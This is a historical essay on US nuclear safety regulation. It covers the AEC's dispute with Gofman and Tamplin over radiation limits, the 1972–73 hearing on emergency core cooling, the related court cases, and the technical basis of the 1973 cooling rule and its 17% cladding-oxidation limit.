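Roger Batzel, Livermore's associate director, pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper in which he called for a halt to building new reactors. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had threatened to withdraw Tamplin's travel money and had returned the paper with "little left in it but the prepositions and conjunctions". At the time, Tamplin told a trade journal only that managers had asked him "to cool it or say things in a different way". The paper he gave was still forceful. Walker thinks the pair exaggerated, but he calls the censorship indefensible.

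In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Gofman had lost two of his twelve, but did not consider that a reprisal because other offices had lost as many or more. Batzel replied that the whole laboratory's budget had shrunk, that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others no longer deserved support. The AEC added that the two men were plainly still free to criticise it, and that they did not need the staff for their work on radiation limits, which relied on published literature.

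Walker does not find this convincing. Budgets fell everywhere, but Tamplin lost far more than others did, and the AEC never really explained why his work had suddenly become a low priority. AEC staff had also drafted a paper on the pros and cons of "definitive action" against the pair. Walker found no clear record of who ordered the cut, but concludes that it was retaliatory "in intent and effect". Seaborg had opposed firing the two men, but formal protection for dissenting staff came only later. The cuts also backfired, because they gave the public a reason unrelated to radiation to believe the critics.

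### The AEC cuts the releases

About eighty people and organisations commented on the "as low as practicable" rule, and many complained that it was too vague. Nineteen utilities and vendors were among those asking the AEC for numbers. Westinghouse warned that without numbers, companies, regulators and hearing boards would argue endlessly about what the phrase meant.

The regulatory staff now had the industry's own comments to cite. In March 1971 it proposed that a plant would comply if it exposed someone living at its boundary to no more than 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the individual limit. It added a goal for the total dose to everyone within fifty miles, initially 100 person-rem a year per 1,000 megawatts of electrical capacity, later raised to 400. Holifield again threatened to withdraw his support, but this time the commissioners went ahead and published the goals for comment in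 June 1971. They wanted to repair the AEC's reputation and feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first.

Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for a tenfold cut, and the AEC was now proposing, in effect, a hundredfold one. Tamplin called it "a step in the right direction". Gofman was unimpressed because the old limits remained in force and the new figures were only design goals for water-cooled power reactors. The AEC staff did say it would enforce the goals in normal operation. A committee of the Health Physics Society, the professional body for radiation protection specialists, objected that such strict goals were unnecessary and would make people distrust any higher limit.

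The AEC could do this easily because most plants already released so little. It had no equally easy way to resolve the doubts about emergency cooling, because even a reactor running at slightly lower power could melt its core if the emergency water never arrived.

### The Academy's estimate

In 1970 the Federal Radiation Council asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* traces the review to Gofman's Senate testimony. The Academy's committee included Bond but neither Gofman nor Tamplin.

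The National Academy of Sciences' *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972) estimated that an extra 5 rem per person over thirty years, equal to the population limit of about 170 millirem a year, would cause roughly 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths annually. It too assumed that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose, because the committee could not rule out that damage to one or a few cells starts a tumour.

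The range was wide because the committee used different models of the risk. Radiation might add a fixed number of cancers for each rem, or it might raise a person's existing cancer risk by a fixed percentage. The second model predicts more deaths because ordinary cancer is common in old age. The extra risk might also last for thirty years or for life. The highest estimate assumed a percentage increase that lasted for life.

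The last column of the table below applies each risk figure to 100 plants of 1,000 megawatts, each exactly meeting the AEC's goal of 400 person-rem. It leaves out anyone living more than fifty miles from a plant.

| Estimate | Risk per million person-rem | Yearly toll if everyone receives 170 millirem | Yearly toll from 100 plants at the 1971 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1969 | 500 cancers | 17,000 cancers | 20 cancers |
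| Gofman and Tamplin, 1970 | 940 cancers | 32,000 cancers | 38 cancers |
| National Academy of Sciences, lowest | 87 deaths | 3,000 deaths | 3 or 4 deaths |
| National Academy of Sciences, highest | 458 deaths | 15,000 deaths | 18 deaths |

Gofman and Tamplin counted cancer cases and the committee counted deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable. Some cancer patients recover, so the first estimate of 17,000 cases could well fall within the committee's range. The second estimate would fit only if fewer than half of the cancers were fatal. Walker calls the pair's estimates implausible, which is fair if he means them as forecasts of the harm nuclear plants would cause. They are much more plausible as estimates of the harm the limit allowed, although the committee assumed the same straight-line relation between dose and cancer and so could not confirm it independently.

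The 170 millirem limit dated from a time when experts thought inherited damage was a greater danger than cancer. The committee wrote that this could no longer be taken for granted if risk rose in a straight line with dose. Gofman and Tamplin had been pressing the same concern about cancer since 1969.

The last column shows how much the AEC's new goals reduced the number of cancers in dispute. The experts still disagreed about the risk per rem by about as much as before, but under the new goals their estimates ranged from a few dozen cancers a year to possibly none.

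### The low-dose question in 2025–2026

Scientists still cannot measure the risk directly, because about a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, which makes a tiny increase very hard to detect. The US limit for members of the public is now 100 millirem a year. The standard "as low as practicable" became "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires companies to keep reducing doses below the legal limits as far as is reasonable.

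In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider this requirement and the straight-line assumption, now known as the linear no-threshold model. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC kept the model because it found no agreed threshold and no alternative ready to use in regulation. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

The agency proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It argued that companies had come to treat the phrase as an order to keep cutting even trivial doses, sometimes at great expense. The basic limits would stay, but companies could apply case by case for higher limits on public doses. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency also asked for comments on raising the limit for radioactive emissions, and that the Union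 of Concerned Scientists replied that there was no technical or practical basis for changing the model's use or the dose-reduction requirement.

The Energy Department had already dropped the requirement for its own reactors. In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to finish its rule within months, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, did not expect major changes at existing large plants. If companies let doses rise towards the limits, the number of deaths will again depend on a risk per rem that nobody has been able to measure at such low doses.

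## 1972–1973: dissenting engineers testify on emergency cooling

The hearing on the interim cooling criteria of June 1971 ran, with breaks, from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973. The commissioners had to decide whether to keep the criteria or replace them. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the law did not require them to hold an oral hearing on a general rule. They held one anyway, as an experiment, and let the participants question each other's witnesses.

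In *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the hearing a watershed because it was the first to let the public examine the AEC's safety policy and how the agency had arrived at it. The Union supplied the technical case against the criteria.

### Who took part

The hearing board had three members. Nathaniel Goodrich, a lawyer, presided. John Buck sat on the AEC's appeal board for licensing cases, and Lawrence Quarles was dean of engineering at the University of Virginia. Ford and Kendall described the board members as AEC employees, which does not quite fit Quarles, though the AEC had picked all three. The board gathered the evidence, but the commissioners kept the decision for themselves and promised to base it on the hearing record.

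The seven main participants were the regulatory staff, four vendors (General Electric, Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering), a group of 17 or 18 utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, an alliance of about sixty citizens' groups and individuals. Maine, Minnesota, Vermont and a local group from Lloyd Harbor played smaller parts. A few outsiders made statements, including Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the AEC was recruiting to estimate accident probabilities.

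Nobody could subpoena witnesses, but each participant had to hand over the documents it relied on. In February 1972 the AEC's commissioners went much further and released internal memoranda they could have withheld, many of them critical of the staff's position. The staff also released drafts of its testimony, its consultants' comments on those drafts, and more than a hundred pages of secretaries' notes from discussions between staff and consultants. The staff estimated that participants received well over 50,000 pages.

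The intervenors spent more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days questioning other participants' witnesses. By April 1973 the transcript exceeded 22,000 pages, and the hearing eventually took 135 days. In the Fermi case of 1957, the unions could not get a single expert to volunteer for them. The intervenors of 1972 also had few experts of their own, but they could question the AEC's.

### The advisers decline to appear

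The intervenors wanted all fifteen members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to testify. The committee replied in a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should get its advice only as written reports representing "a consensus of the Committee", and that neither members nor their staff should take part personally. The commissioners agreed, citing the committee's make-up and duties under the law, and allowed the intervenors to send a reasonable number of written questions instead.

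There were good reasons to keep the members from testifying. They worked part-time, had many licence reviews to complete, and could have been kept on the stand for weeks by hostile lawyers. They might also have spoken less freely in private if they expected to defend every remark in public. But four of them had testified in the Fermi hearing, and their answers gave the clearest account of what the experts disagreed about. The consensus letter in that case had not shown how widely the members' confidence varied, and a hearing board that receives only the consensus view cannot tell how evenly a committee is divided.

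In September 1972 the intervenors submitted 86 questions. The board allowed fifteen outright and three more on conditions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered seventeen of them under oath in October, and conceded a good deal:

| Question | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the approved computer models always overestimate the highest cladding temperature? | No. The result depends on judgements about many inputs |
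| Has anyone measured how conservative the models are in a meaningful way? | No, but they are conservative enough for interim use |
| Has anyone established meaningful confidence limits for them? | The committee knew of none |
| Can anyone establish a model's overall conservatism without measuring the uncertainties? | No. Formal computation cannot give the uncertainty of a result if the uncertainties of the inputs are unknown |
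| Do the interim criteria give every plant the same margin? | Probably not, but they need not |

The fourth answer is the most important, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company calculates a peak temperature of 2,250°F, just under the limit of 2,300°F. Its cautious assumptions raised the figure by 300°F, but an unsuitable formula lowered it by 100°F. The real temperature would then be 2,050°F, which is comfortably safe. If the formula had instead lowered the figure by 500°F, the real temperature would be 2,450°F, which is above the limit. Someone who knows only that the calculation contains cautious assumptions cannot tell which case applies.

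The intervenors also asked which parts of the models nobody had proved to be conservative. The committee listed thirteen items that together covered most of the calculation, including the numerical methods, the heat stored in the fuel at the start, the flow out of the break, blocked channels, decay heat, brittle cladding, and how fast water would refill the core. It counted an item as proved only if experiments and supporting analysis had fully confirmed it, so an item on the list might still have been conservative.

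The committee still found "reasonable assurance" that current reactors could run without undue risk. It had used almost the same sentence in January, before the hearing began. The conclusion may well have been right, but the committee did not explain how it reached it with thirteen items unproven, and the intervenors could not ask. Their complaint that the AEC should have made the members testify failed. The staff suggested that the intervenors were simply unhappy with the committee's conclusion.

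David Okrent added his own remarks. General Electric had designed its recent reactors so that either a spray above the core or low-pressure flooding could cool the core alone. Okrent wanted an approved model for the flooding system working by itself. His note shows that a member could state a separate view in writing without obviously harming the committee.

### The engineers' objections

The regulatory staff called thirteen witnesses to support its position. It also presented five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that had taken over the AEC's Idaho reactor research. At least at first, some of them disagreed with the staff about the computer programs, the flow of water through a damaged core, and the strength of the cladding.

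L. J. Ybarrondo, an Aerojet engineer, objected to the programs' formulas for heat transfer, which were based on measurements under steady conditions. In a blowdown, pressure, flow and temperature all change within seconds, and Ybarrondo said that using these formulas for such an event was not necessarily conservative. The ACRS agreed, because nobody had measured heat transfer across the full range of fast changes, but it thought analysts could usually compensate by choosing cautious enough inputs.

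The programs also estimated how much water would flow past the hottest fuel by multiplying the calculated average flow through the core by 0.8. The committee called this figure arbitrary and said the right one could be higher or lower. If the true factor in some accident were 0.6, the hottest fuel would get a quarter less water than the programs assumed.

Swollen fuel rods made the flow even harder to predict. In the FLECHT experiments, the industry and the AEC had heated full-length bundles of simulated fuel rods and cooled them with water from below or sprays from above. In some tests of cooling from below, they used plates to imitate the narrowing that swollen rods would cause. The ACRS did not accept the plates as a definitive guide to a real core because they did not settle how damaged rods would behave or where the diverted water would go. It also said that none of the FLECHT tests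 demonstrated that a whole emergency cooling system would work. The tests measured heat transfer in one phase of the accident, which is useful for building a model but does not show that the water would reach the core.

Experts from Oak Ridge and the regulatory staff disagreed about whether William Cottrell's group had been right in 1971 to doubt the 2,300°F limit on cladding temperature, and about what should replace it. The ACRS suggested considering a limit that accounted for how long the cladding stayed hot.

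Another weakness was the staff's limited ability to check calculations for boiling-water reactors. For pressurised-water reactors, the staff could compare several vendors' models with independent ones. For boiling-water reactors, General Electric had the only vendor model. The AEC had been licensing these plants for years, but the ACRS said that the staff had only recently become able to analyse them independently.

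### How the staff and vendors replied

The staff responded mainly by changing its position. In October 1972 it filed new testimony, and in April 1973 it proposed a lower temperature limit and a separate limit on how much of the cladding could react with steam, citing brittleness experiments in the hearing record. It also wanted to replace the 0.8 factor with a more realistic calculation of flow in the hottest part of the core. Companies would have to calculate explicitly how rods swell and burst, and how steam entering a burst rod reacts with the inside of the cladding.

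The Atomic Energy Commission's staff also proposed requiring companies to test their programs. A program divides the cooling system into a limited number of compartments and calculates what happens in each. If using smaller compartments noticeably changes the answer, the original answer depended partly on how the program divided the system. Companies would have to check for this and show how the result changed when they varied the inputs.

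The staff did not accept that the interim criteria had been unsafe. It presented the new criteria as an improvement and argued that plants could use the interim ones during the changeover. It acknowledged that some of its consultants still disagreed with particular judgements, but said that there was still an overall consensus and that many experts thought the new proposal too strict.

The vendors and utilities agreed that the staff's revised criteria were conservative. The evidence ranged from support for a cladding limit of 2,700°F to a call for something close to a moratorium on new licences. Babcock & Wilcox, Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering offered further technical information after the questioning had finished, but the staff refused to use it because it was incomplete and outside the record. This was fair to the intervenors, who had not been able to question it, but it also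 kept the latest data out of a decision about physics. The staff promised to review new results and propose changes where needed.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) accepted the staff's proposal in September, but the committee wanted new plants to go further. Their emergency cooling should have enough varied and spare flow that engineers could judge it "without undue requirement for complex evaluation techniques". This was sensible, because when experts cannot agree about a calculation, a designer can sometimes build a machine whose safety depends less on it. The committee also complained that companies' commercial secrecy was holding back the technical work.

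Outside the hearing, the National Science Foundation helped pay for a California Institute of Technology review of the disputed evidence. In *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness*, Finlayson (1975) examined essentially all the items the ACRS had called unproven. He stressed how quickly water refills the core, the question behind the fears of steam binding, and recommended minimum rates of cooling during refilling, more large-scale tests and better designs. He took comments from General Electric, Westinghouse, the AEC, and Ford and Kendall, but kept responsibility for the conclusions. The hearing had no such reviewer, since every main participant was defending a position.

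### The staff members who disagreed

Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, largely rejected the staff's original position. Rosen had already criticised the computer programs at the O'Hare meeting in 1971. The staff put both men's views into the record but did not name the men in its concluding statement.

According to Wellock, critics said that the AEC had tried to silence a dissenting witness from its own staff, and the hearing made the agency look more interested in promoting nuclear power than in making it safe. The AEC's staff answered that it had sought "every point of view available", released privileged memoranda and made witnesses available for questioning. During the rebuttal phase, the intervenors asked to question another fifteen people. The staff offered thirteen of them and said the other two had nothing to do with the new testimony. According to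 the staff, the intervenors dropped the request after the board insisted that questions stay on technical subjects about which these witnesses had expressed views.

The release of the documents is strong evidence against outright suppression, because an engineer's superiors could not hide a critical memorandum once the intervenors had it. But the staff's reply did not address subtler pressure. The AEC paid for the work at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, and Rosen and Colmar worked for the officials they were contradicting, so the intervenors' access to these witnesses does not show that the witnesses felt free to speak.

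The staff's remark that some laboratory witnesses had disagreed "at least initially" can also be read in two ways. The witnesses may have softened their objections under pressure, or they may have had less to object to after the staff tightened its proposals. The staff did move towards the critics on cladding and flow, which gives the second explanation some support but does not rule out the first.

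### What the hearing left out

In February 1972, less than a month after the hearing began, the commissioners complained about its slow pace and told participants to concentrate on the technical merits of the criteria. The intervenors objected to the rulings that followed and accused the board of "prejudicial misconduct".

| Subject | Staff's reason for excluding or limiting it | Case for including it |
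|---|---|---|
| Causes of the accident | The rule starts from a pipe that has already broken | The cause may damage other equipment that the plant needs |
| Probability of the accident | Same reason, and the environmental statement covered it | People can tolerate larger gaps in knowledge if the accident is rarer |
| Consequences of a melted core | The rule concerns preventing one | The size of the disaster affects how much margin is enough |
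| Defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection | It was useful background, but not the main subject | The AEC relied on the other layers when it defended the criteria |
| Leaking steam generator tubes | Other regulations covered them | Leaks could add steam where steam already obstructs the emergency water |
| A burst pressure vessel | Other regulations covered it | Emergency cooling may be useless if the vessel cannot hold water |
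| Shrinking fuel pellets | Fuels differ, so each plant needed its own review | The staff's proposed rule still told companies to allow for the effect |
| Particular cooling designs | The rule set a standard for any design to meet | Real designs show whether the standard tests the right things |

The staff defended the rulings by arguing that anything outside the hearing was also outside the resulting rule, so an objector could still raise it in a licensing case or ask for another rulemaking. The staff also said that a hearing has to stop somewhere, which is hard to dispute given that this one produced 22,000 pages. Excluding vessel failure seems reasonable on these grounds, since it was a large subject with its own experts and regulations.

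The argument works less well for particular designs. In December 1971 the licensing board for the Pilgrim plant refused to hear challenges to the interim criteria because the national hearing would deal with them. The national hearing then left individual designs to the licensing boards. Someone who thought a design could meet the criteria and still fail had to challenge the criteria at the national hearing and the design before a licensing board.

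The ruling on probability is also hard to defend because the AEC's staff called the accident "highly unlikely" in the same statement in which they defended keeping the question out. The intervenors could comment on the environmental statement, and the commissioners offered a hearing on parts of it that did not repeat earlier testimony. But the AEC had failed to produce a credible probability in 1965 and did not yet have a better one.

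### Dissent in the courts

General Electric and the intervenors disagreed on most issues, but both wanted the AEC to follow the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the view that the record showed was more likely. The staff replied that the law required only "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". Under that test, an agency can choose between two reasonable expert opinions. Judges reviewing the AEC's decisions allowed it at least as much discretion.

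In the first of two important cases, the Union of Concerned Scientists raised 31 safety objections to the Pilgrim plant. The licensing board treated ten of them as challenges to AEC regulations or the cooling criteria, and never ruled on whether those ten were sound. The AEC licensed the plant at full power in September 1972, while the national hearing was still going on. The Union argued that the AEC should have waited or limited the plant's power.

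Judge Carl McGowan rejected this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974). He reasoned that if an agency could not move such disputes into a single rulemaking and go on issuing licences, intervenors could impose a moratorium just by raising them. The Union had pointed to the Oak Ridge letter and to a February 1971 memorandum in which Milton Shaw's own office said "no assurance is yet available" that emergency water would arrive fast enough to save the fuel. McGowan answered that other experts disagreed with the letter and that the memorandum predated the interim criteria. The AEC had admitted the gaps in its knowledge when it issued those criteria, and had used cautious assumptions to cover them.

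McGowan wrote that "unanimity among scientists, let alone empirical certainty, is rarely to be expected". This is surely right, and if any qualified dissenter could stop a licence, nearly all licences would be stopped. But McGowan also said that substantial evidence against the criteria would have required deeper thought, then discounted the Oak Ridge letter largely because experts disagreed about it. Experts disagree about every dissent, so the opinion gives little help in deciding which dissents should count.

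The other case began in 1973. *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) describes a complaint by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth that the AEC had abused its discretion by licensing twenty plants under the interim criteria. According to the judge's summary (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973), they argued that the law required a "definitive finding of safety" before licensing. The judge refused an injunction, finding that the plaintiffs would probably lose and that a shutdown would impose substantial costs on utilities and the public. He dismissed the case because they had not gone to the AEC first.

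They then petitioned the AEC, which refused. It said it could not guarantee "risk-free operation" and that the law required reasonable assurance. It added that none of the experts Nader relied on supported shutting the plants. The last point was fair if true, and it fits Rosen's view in 1971 that plants could keep running until LOFT produced results.

The appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975. Robinson reasoned that if the AEC had to close plants whenever a witness criticised its rules, it could never investigate whether the rules needed improving. This is the best argument in either case, because a regulator that must close plants when it hears of a problem has good reason not to ask about problems. Robinson also faulted the petitioners for staying out of the rulemaking and then attacking the criteria, and he thought judges should be especially slow to interfere with a temporary decision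 while an agency was still studying the problem.

His handling of the expert evidence was weaker. He relied on the "vast majority" of witnesses who supported interim use of the criteria. Most witnesses came from vendors, utilities, the AEC and its contractors, so the count reflects who employed reactor experts as well as what independent experts would have thought. He also wrote that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had given the criteria "unqualified support", but the committee had said in January 1972 that some provisions "may not be conservative", and it added the thirteen unproven items in sworn answers that October.

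McGowan said the court had no basis to doubt that a loss-of-coolant accident was improbable, but the AEC had kept evidence on that question out of its hearing. Both judges decided that the AEC had acted reasonably. That was much easier to decide than whether emergency cooling would work, which neither judge claimed to know.

### The AEC breaks up

Several of the people and institutions involved in the hearing were gone within two years. In May 1973 the AEC, now under Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division and into a new one under the physicist Herbert Kouts. Shaw left soon afterwards. The hearing had exposed complaints about how his division treated safety researchers, which may well have contributed to these changes, but Ray was also a newcomer with her own ideas about the agency.

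Alvin Weinberg left Oak Ridge at the end of 1973 after eighteen years as director. He later linked his removal to his outspokenness on reactor safety. But he had also promoted a different kind of breeder reactor from the sodium-cooled one that Shaw and the Joint Committee wanted, so both disputes could have contributed. His staff's testimony may have further weakened his position, although the timing alone does not prove that.

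The causes of the AEC's break-up are better documented, and several came before the hearing. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a court ruled that the AEC was not properly considering environmental effects. President Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment. According to Wellock, the White House and members of Congress were already proposing before the hearing to fold the agency into a larger one for energy and resources. After the hearing began, even members of the Joint Committee said they were interested in breaking up the AEC.

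The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the AEC, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Congress meant the split to ease the old conflict between these two duties. The hearing gave critics vivid new examples of that conflict, but nobody can say whether Congress would have kept the AEC together if the hearing hadn't happened.

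## The 1973 cooling rule and what later tests showed

On 28 December 1973 the AEC's commissioners replaced the interim criteria with a permanent rule and explained it in a 140-page opinion. The rule, *Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Federal Register, 1974), set five requirements for water-cooled reactors whose fuel was clad in Zircaloy, the usual zirconium alloy:

- the calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C)
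- oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point
- the cladding's reaction with water or steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted
- the core must keep a shape that water can cool
- after the emergency system has done its first job, the core must stay cool for as long as its long-lived radioactivity requires

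The temperature limit was 100°F lower than before. The oxidation limit was new, and it quantified the old requirement that the cladding must not become too brittle. The oxidation limit applied to the worst spot on the worst fuel rod, while the hydrogen limit applied to the whole core.

Owners of operating plants had six months to submit new calculations, two months more than the Atomic Energy Commission's staff had proposed, and could ask for an extension. From then on, they had to run their plants within both the old restrictions and any new ones the calculations showed were necessary.

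### An agreed calculation in place of a test

Nobody could check a full-size plant against these limits by experiment, so the commissioners also prescribed the calculation. Appendix K of the rule listed equations that companies could use and assumptions that they had to make, including these:

| Part of the accident | What companies had to assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power beforehand | 102% of the licensed power, for long enough to build up the maximum decay heat |
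| Decay heat | 1.2 times the value in a proposed industry standard |
| Size of the break | Whichever gives the worst result, up to a complete cut through the largest pipe |
| Equipment | The most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling system has happened |
| Emergency water injected while steam is sweeping it out of the vessel | All of it is lost |
| Cooling during the blowdown | Once a spot on a rod is too hot for efficient boiling, that boiling does not return until water refills the core |
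| Water rising through the core at less than an inch per second | Only steam cools the fuel |

The assumptions about power and decay heat alone add about 22% to the calculated decay heat. For a typical plant that actually produced 224 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown, the calculation would have to use about 274 megawatts.

Two engineers could disagree about how much emergency water would reach the core and still get the same answer, because Appendix K required both to leave the water injected early in the accident out of their calculations. The regulator could then decide on a licence without waiting for them to agree. But the result was not a forecast, and nobody could say how far the calculated temperature was above the real one.

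The commissioners tried to describe the margin. They thought the assumptions about cooling during the blowdown probably provided a margin of several hundred degrees Fahrenheit, and that the assumed operating history overstated decay heat by 5 to 15%. They expected the prescribed equation for the reaction with steam to err on the safe side, but could not say by how much. They admitted that the assumption about heat stored in the fuel described an unlikely moment for an accident and was "not necessarily a margin over the extreme condition". Their account was more informative than the ACRS's sworn answers of 1972, but gave no figure for the margin in the calculation as a whole.

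### Where the 17% came from

The oxidation limit looks arbitrary, but it came from a series of experiments and calculations. Hache and Chung, in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, reconstruct it from the hearing record. (LOCA stands for loss-of-coolant accident.)

Cladding that has reacted with very hot steam has layers. The surface is zirconium oxide, which is brittle. The alpha layer beneath it is metal that has absorbed so much oxygen that it is brittle too. The metal below that is called the beta layer, after the crystal form it had while hot. It can still bend, and the strength of the tube depends on it.

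D. O. Hobson of Oak Ridge measured how much beta metal a tube needs in order to bend before it breaks. He oxidised Zircaloy tubes in steam on both sides, quenched them in water and cut them into short rings. He squeezed the rings slowly or struck them, at temperatures between 23 and 150°C, and fitted the broken pieces back together to see whether the metal had bent at all. A ring with less beta metal had to be warmer to bend.

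To turn this into a limit, the Oak Ridge researchers suggested that the cladding should still bend at 275°F (135°C), about the boiling point of water at the pressure expected while the core refills. In the slow tests, rings at that temperature lost all their ductility when the beta layer made up about 58% of the oxidised wall and the brittle layers made up the other 42%. Because the wall thickens as it takes up oxygen, the brittle layers were equivalent to about 44% of the original wall. In October 1972 the regulatory staff proposed this ratio, 0.44, as the limit.

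By April 1973 the staff preferred to limit total oxidation, meaning the share of the cladding's original thickness that would be used up if all the oxygen absorbed at one spot formed oxide. The staff calculated it with the Baker–Just equation, a 1962 formula for the reaction between zirconium and steam. On a chart of temperatures and times, every combination that produced a ratio of 0.44 also gave a calculated oxidation above 17%. Cladding that stayed below 17% should therefore stay below a ratio of 0.44.

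Other tests gave similar results. When Combustion Engineering compressed its own rings, only those above 17% failed. In six earlier tests, researchers had quenched hot tubes. Two broke, at about 19% and 30%, although one survived at 21%. The commissioners found "a remarkable uniformity of opinion" about the limit, which was rare in this hearing.

The Baker–Just equation is:

*w*² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × *t* × *e*^(−45,500/*RT*)

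Here *w* is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, *t* is the time in seconds, *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *R* is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. Take a wall 0.625 mm thick with steam on both sides, held at the new limit of 1,204°C, or about 1,477 K:

1. 17% of the wall is 0.106 mm, so each side loses 0.053 mm.
2. Zirconium weighs about 6.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so each square centimetre of surface loses about 34.5 milligrams.
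3. At this temperature the equation reduces to *w*² = 6.2*t*, which gives *t* = 34.5² / 6.2, or roughly 190 seconds.

So cladding at the 2,200°F limit would reach 17% oxidation in little more than three minutes. At the old limit of 2,300°F, it would take about 110 seconds. The time also grows with the square of the wall's thickness, so a tube that swelled until its wall was only 0.5 mm thick would reach 17% in about two minutes at 2,200°F. If steam reached only the outside, the original wall would last about thirteen minutes. The rule therefore made companies use the thickness after swelling and count oxidation on the inside of any tube they calculated would burst.

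The 17% limit also depends on the equation used to calculate oxidation. The Baker–Just equation tends to overestimate oxidation, and Hache and Chung point out that a more accurate formula would have put the threshold below 17%. Keeping the 17% limit while switching to a more accurate formula therefore relaxes the rule, perhaps unintentionally.

The temperature limit addressed a problem that the oxidation limit did not. Six of the Oak Ridge samples had spent only two minutes at 2,400°F, and more than 65% of their thickness was still beta metal. By the 58% threshold they should have bent, but they all broke without bending. Hotter beta metal can dissolve more oxygen, and above about 0.7% by weight the metal itself becomes brittle near room temperature. It can dissolve that much at 2,400°F but not at 2,200°F. Both limits are therefore needed, the oxidation limit to keep enough beta metal in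 the wall and the temperature limit to keep that metal from turning brittle.

### Which objections changed the rule

The Oak Ridge scientists who had doubted the 2,300°F limit got most of what they wanted. The commissioners also adopted the staff's proposals on swollen and burst rods and on the flow past the hottest fuel. Companies now had to calculate that flow for an area no larger than one bundle of rods, allowing for blocked channels.

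L. J. Ybarrondo's objection to formulas based on steady conditions partly succeeded. The commissioners accepted many of these formulas, but barred companies from assuming a return to efficient boiling during the blowdown and required them to compare some of the formulas with experimental data. They also rejected the existing heat-transfer formulas derived from the FLECHT experiments. Companies could use new formulas only after comparing them with the FLECHT data and showing that they were conservative.

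The broader objections had much less effect. The AEC did not stop licensing or demand a large-scale test first. It reworded the definition of a loss-of-coolant accident to cover only broken pipes, which left out a burst pressure vessel, a possibility the intervenors had tried to raise. The ACRS had wanted new plants to have emergency cooling that was easier to analyse, but under the rule the AEC judged whatever system a company proposed by its calculated performance. Those who wanted a looser rule did not persuade the commissioners to allow temperatures up to 2,700°F.

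The commissioners refused to base the limits on quench tests, in which researchers heated pieces of cladding in steam and cooled them suddenly with water. Many pieces survived, and the commissioners called these results "reassuring". But they wrote that basing the limits on them would assume a knowledge of what happens inside the core "that we do not believe is justified".

They were concerned that the test pieces had been free to shrink during cooling. In a reactor, metal grids hold the rods in place, and swollen rods may press against each other. A rod that cannot shrink freely is pulled lengthwise while it undergoes thermal shock from the water. The staff thought the shock was probably the largest load, but lacked the evidence to ignore the others. The commissioners doubted that anyone could list all the stresses in advance, so they wanted cladding that could still bend, whatever the stress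 turned out to be.

Later tests showed they were right to worry. In the early 1980s Japanese researchers fixed both ends of their tubes before quenching them, and these tubes broke after much less oxidation than free ones. The 17% limit still protected them, but without the large margin the free tubes had. Hache and Chung could not tell whether this clamping was realistic or too severe. In a French test on a bundle of rods, one rod broke up at only about 16% oxidation, although it had reached 1,330°C, well above the temperature limit. A limit based on the free tubes could easily have been too lenient.

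### Outside reviews and new research

At Caltech, Finlayson reviewed the hearing evidence to find which of the disputed quantities mattered most. This was useful because the hearing had produced a long, unranked list of unproven items. He recommended a minimum cooling rate, which could also be expressed as a minimum speed for the water refilling the core.

The AEC's rule had no such minimum. It only penalised slow refilling. If the water rose at less than one inch per second, companies could count only on steam to cool the core. At one inch per second, water takes 144 seconds to climb a twelve-foot core, compared with the 190 seconds that a hot tube can spend at the temperature limit. Steam and droplets would cool the upper part of the core before the water arrived, but the comparison shows why Finlayson cared about the speed. Experimenters can also measure the speed of rising water directly,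 while the peak temperature in a full-size plant can only be calculated with a computer program.

Another independent group, whose report Physics Today summarised in 1975, called for a "greatly expanded and somewhat redirected" research programme to reduce the remaining uncertainties. According to Bennett, Tong and Murley's *Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, the NRC's programme a little later focused mostly on the loss-of-coolant accident, largely because of the hearing. Safety analysts, though, had listed some 47 events that could start an accident.

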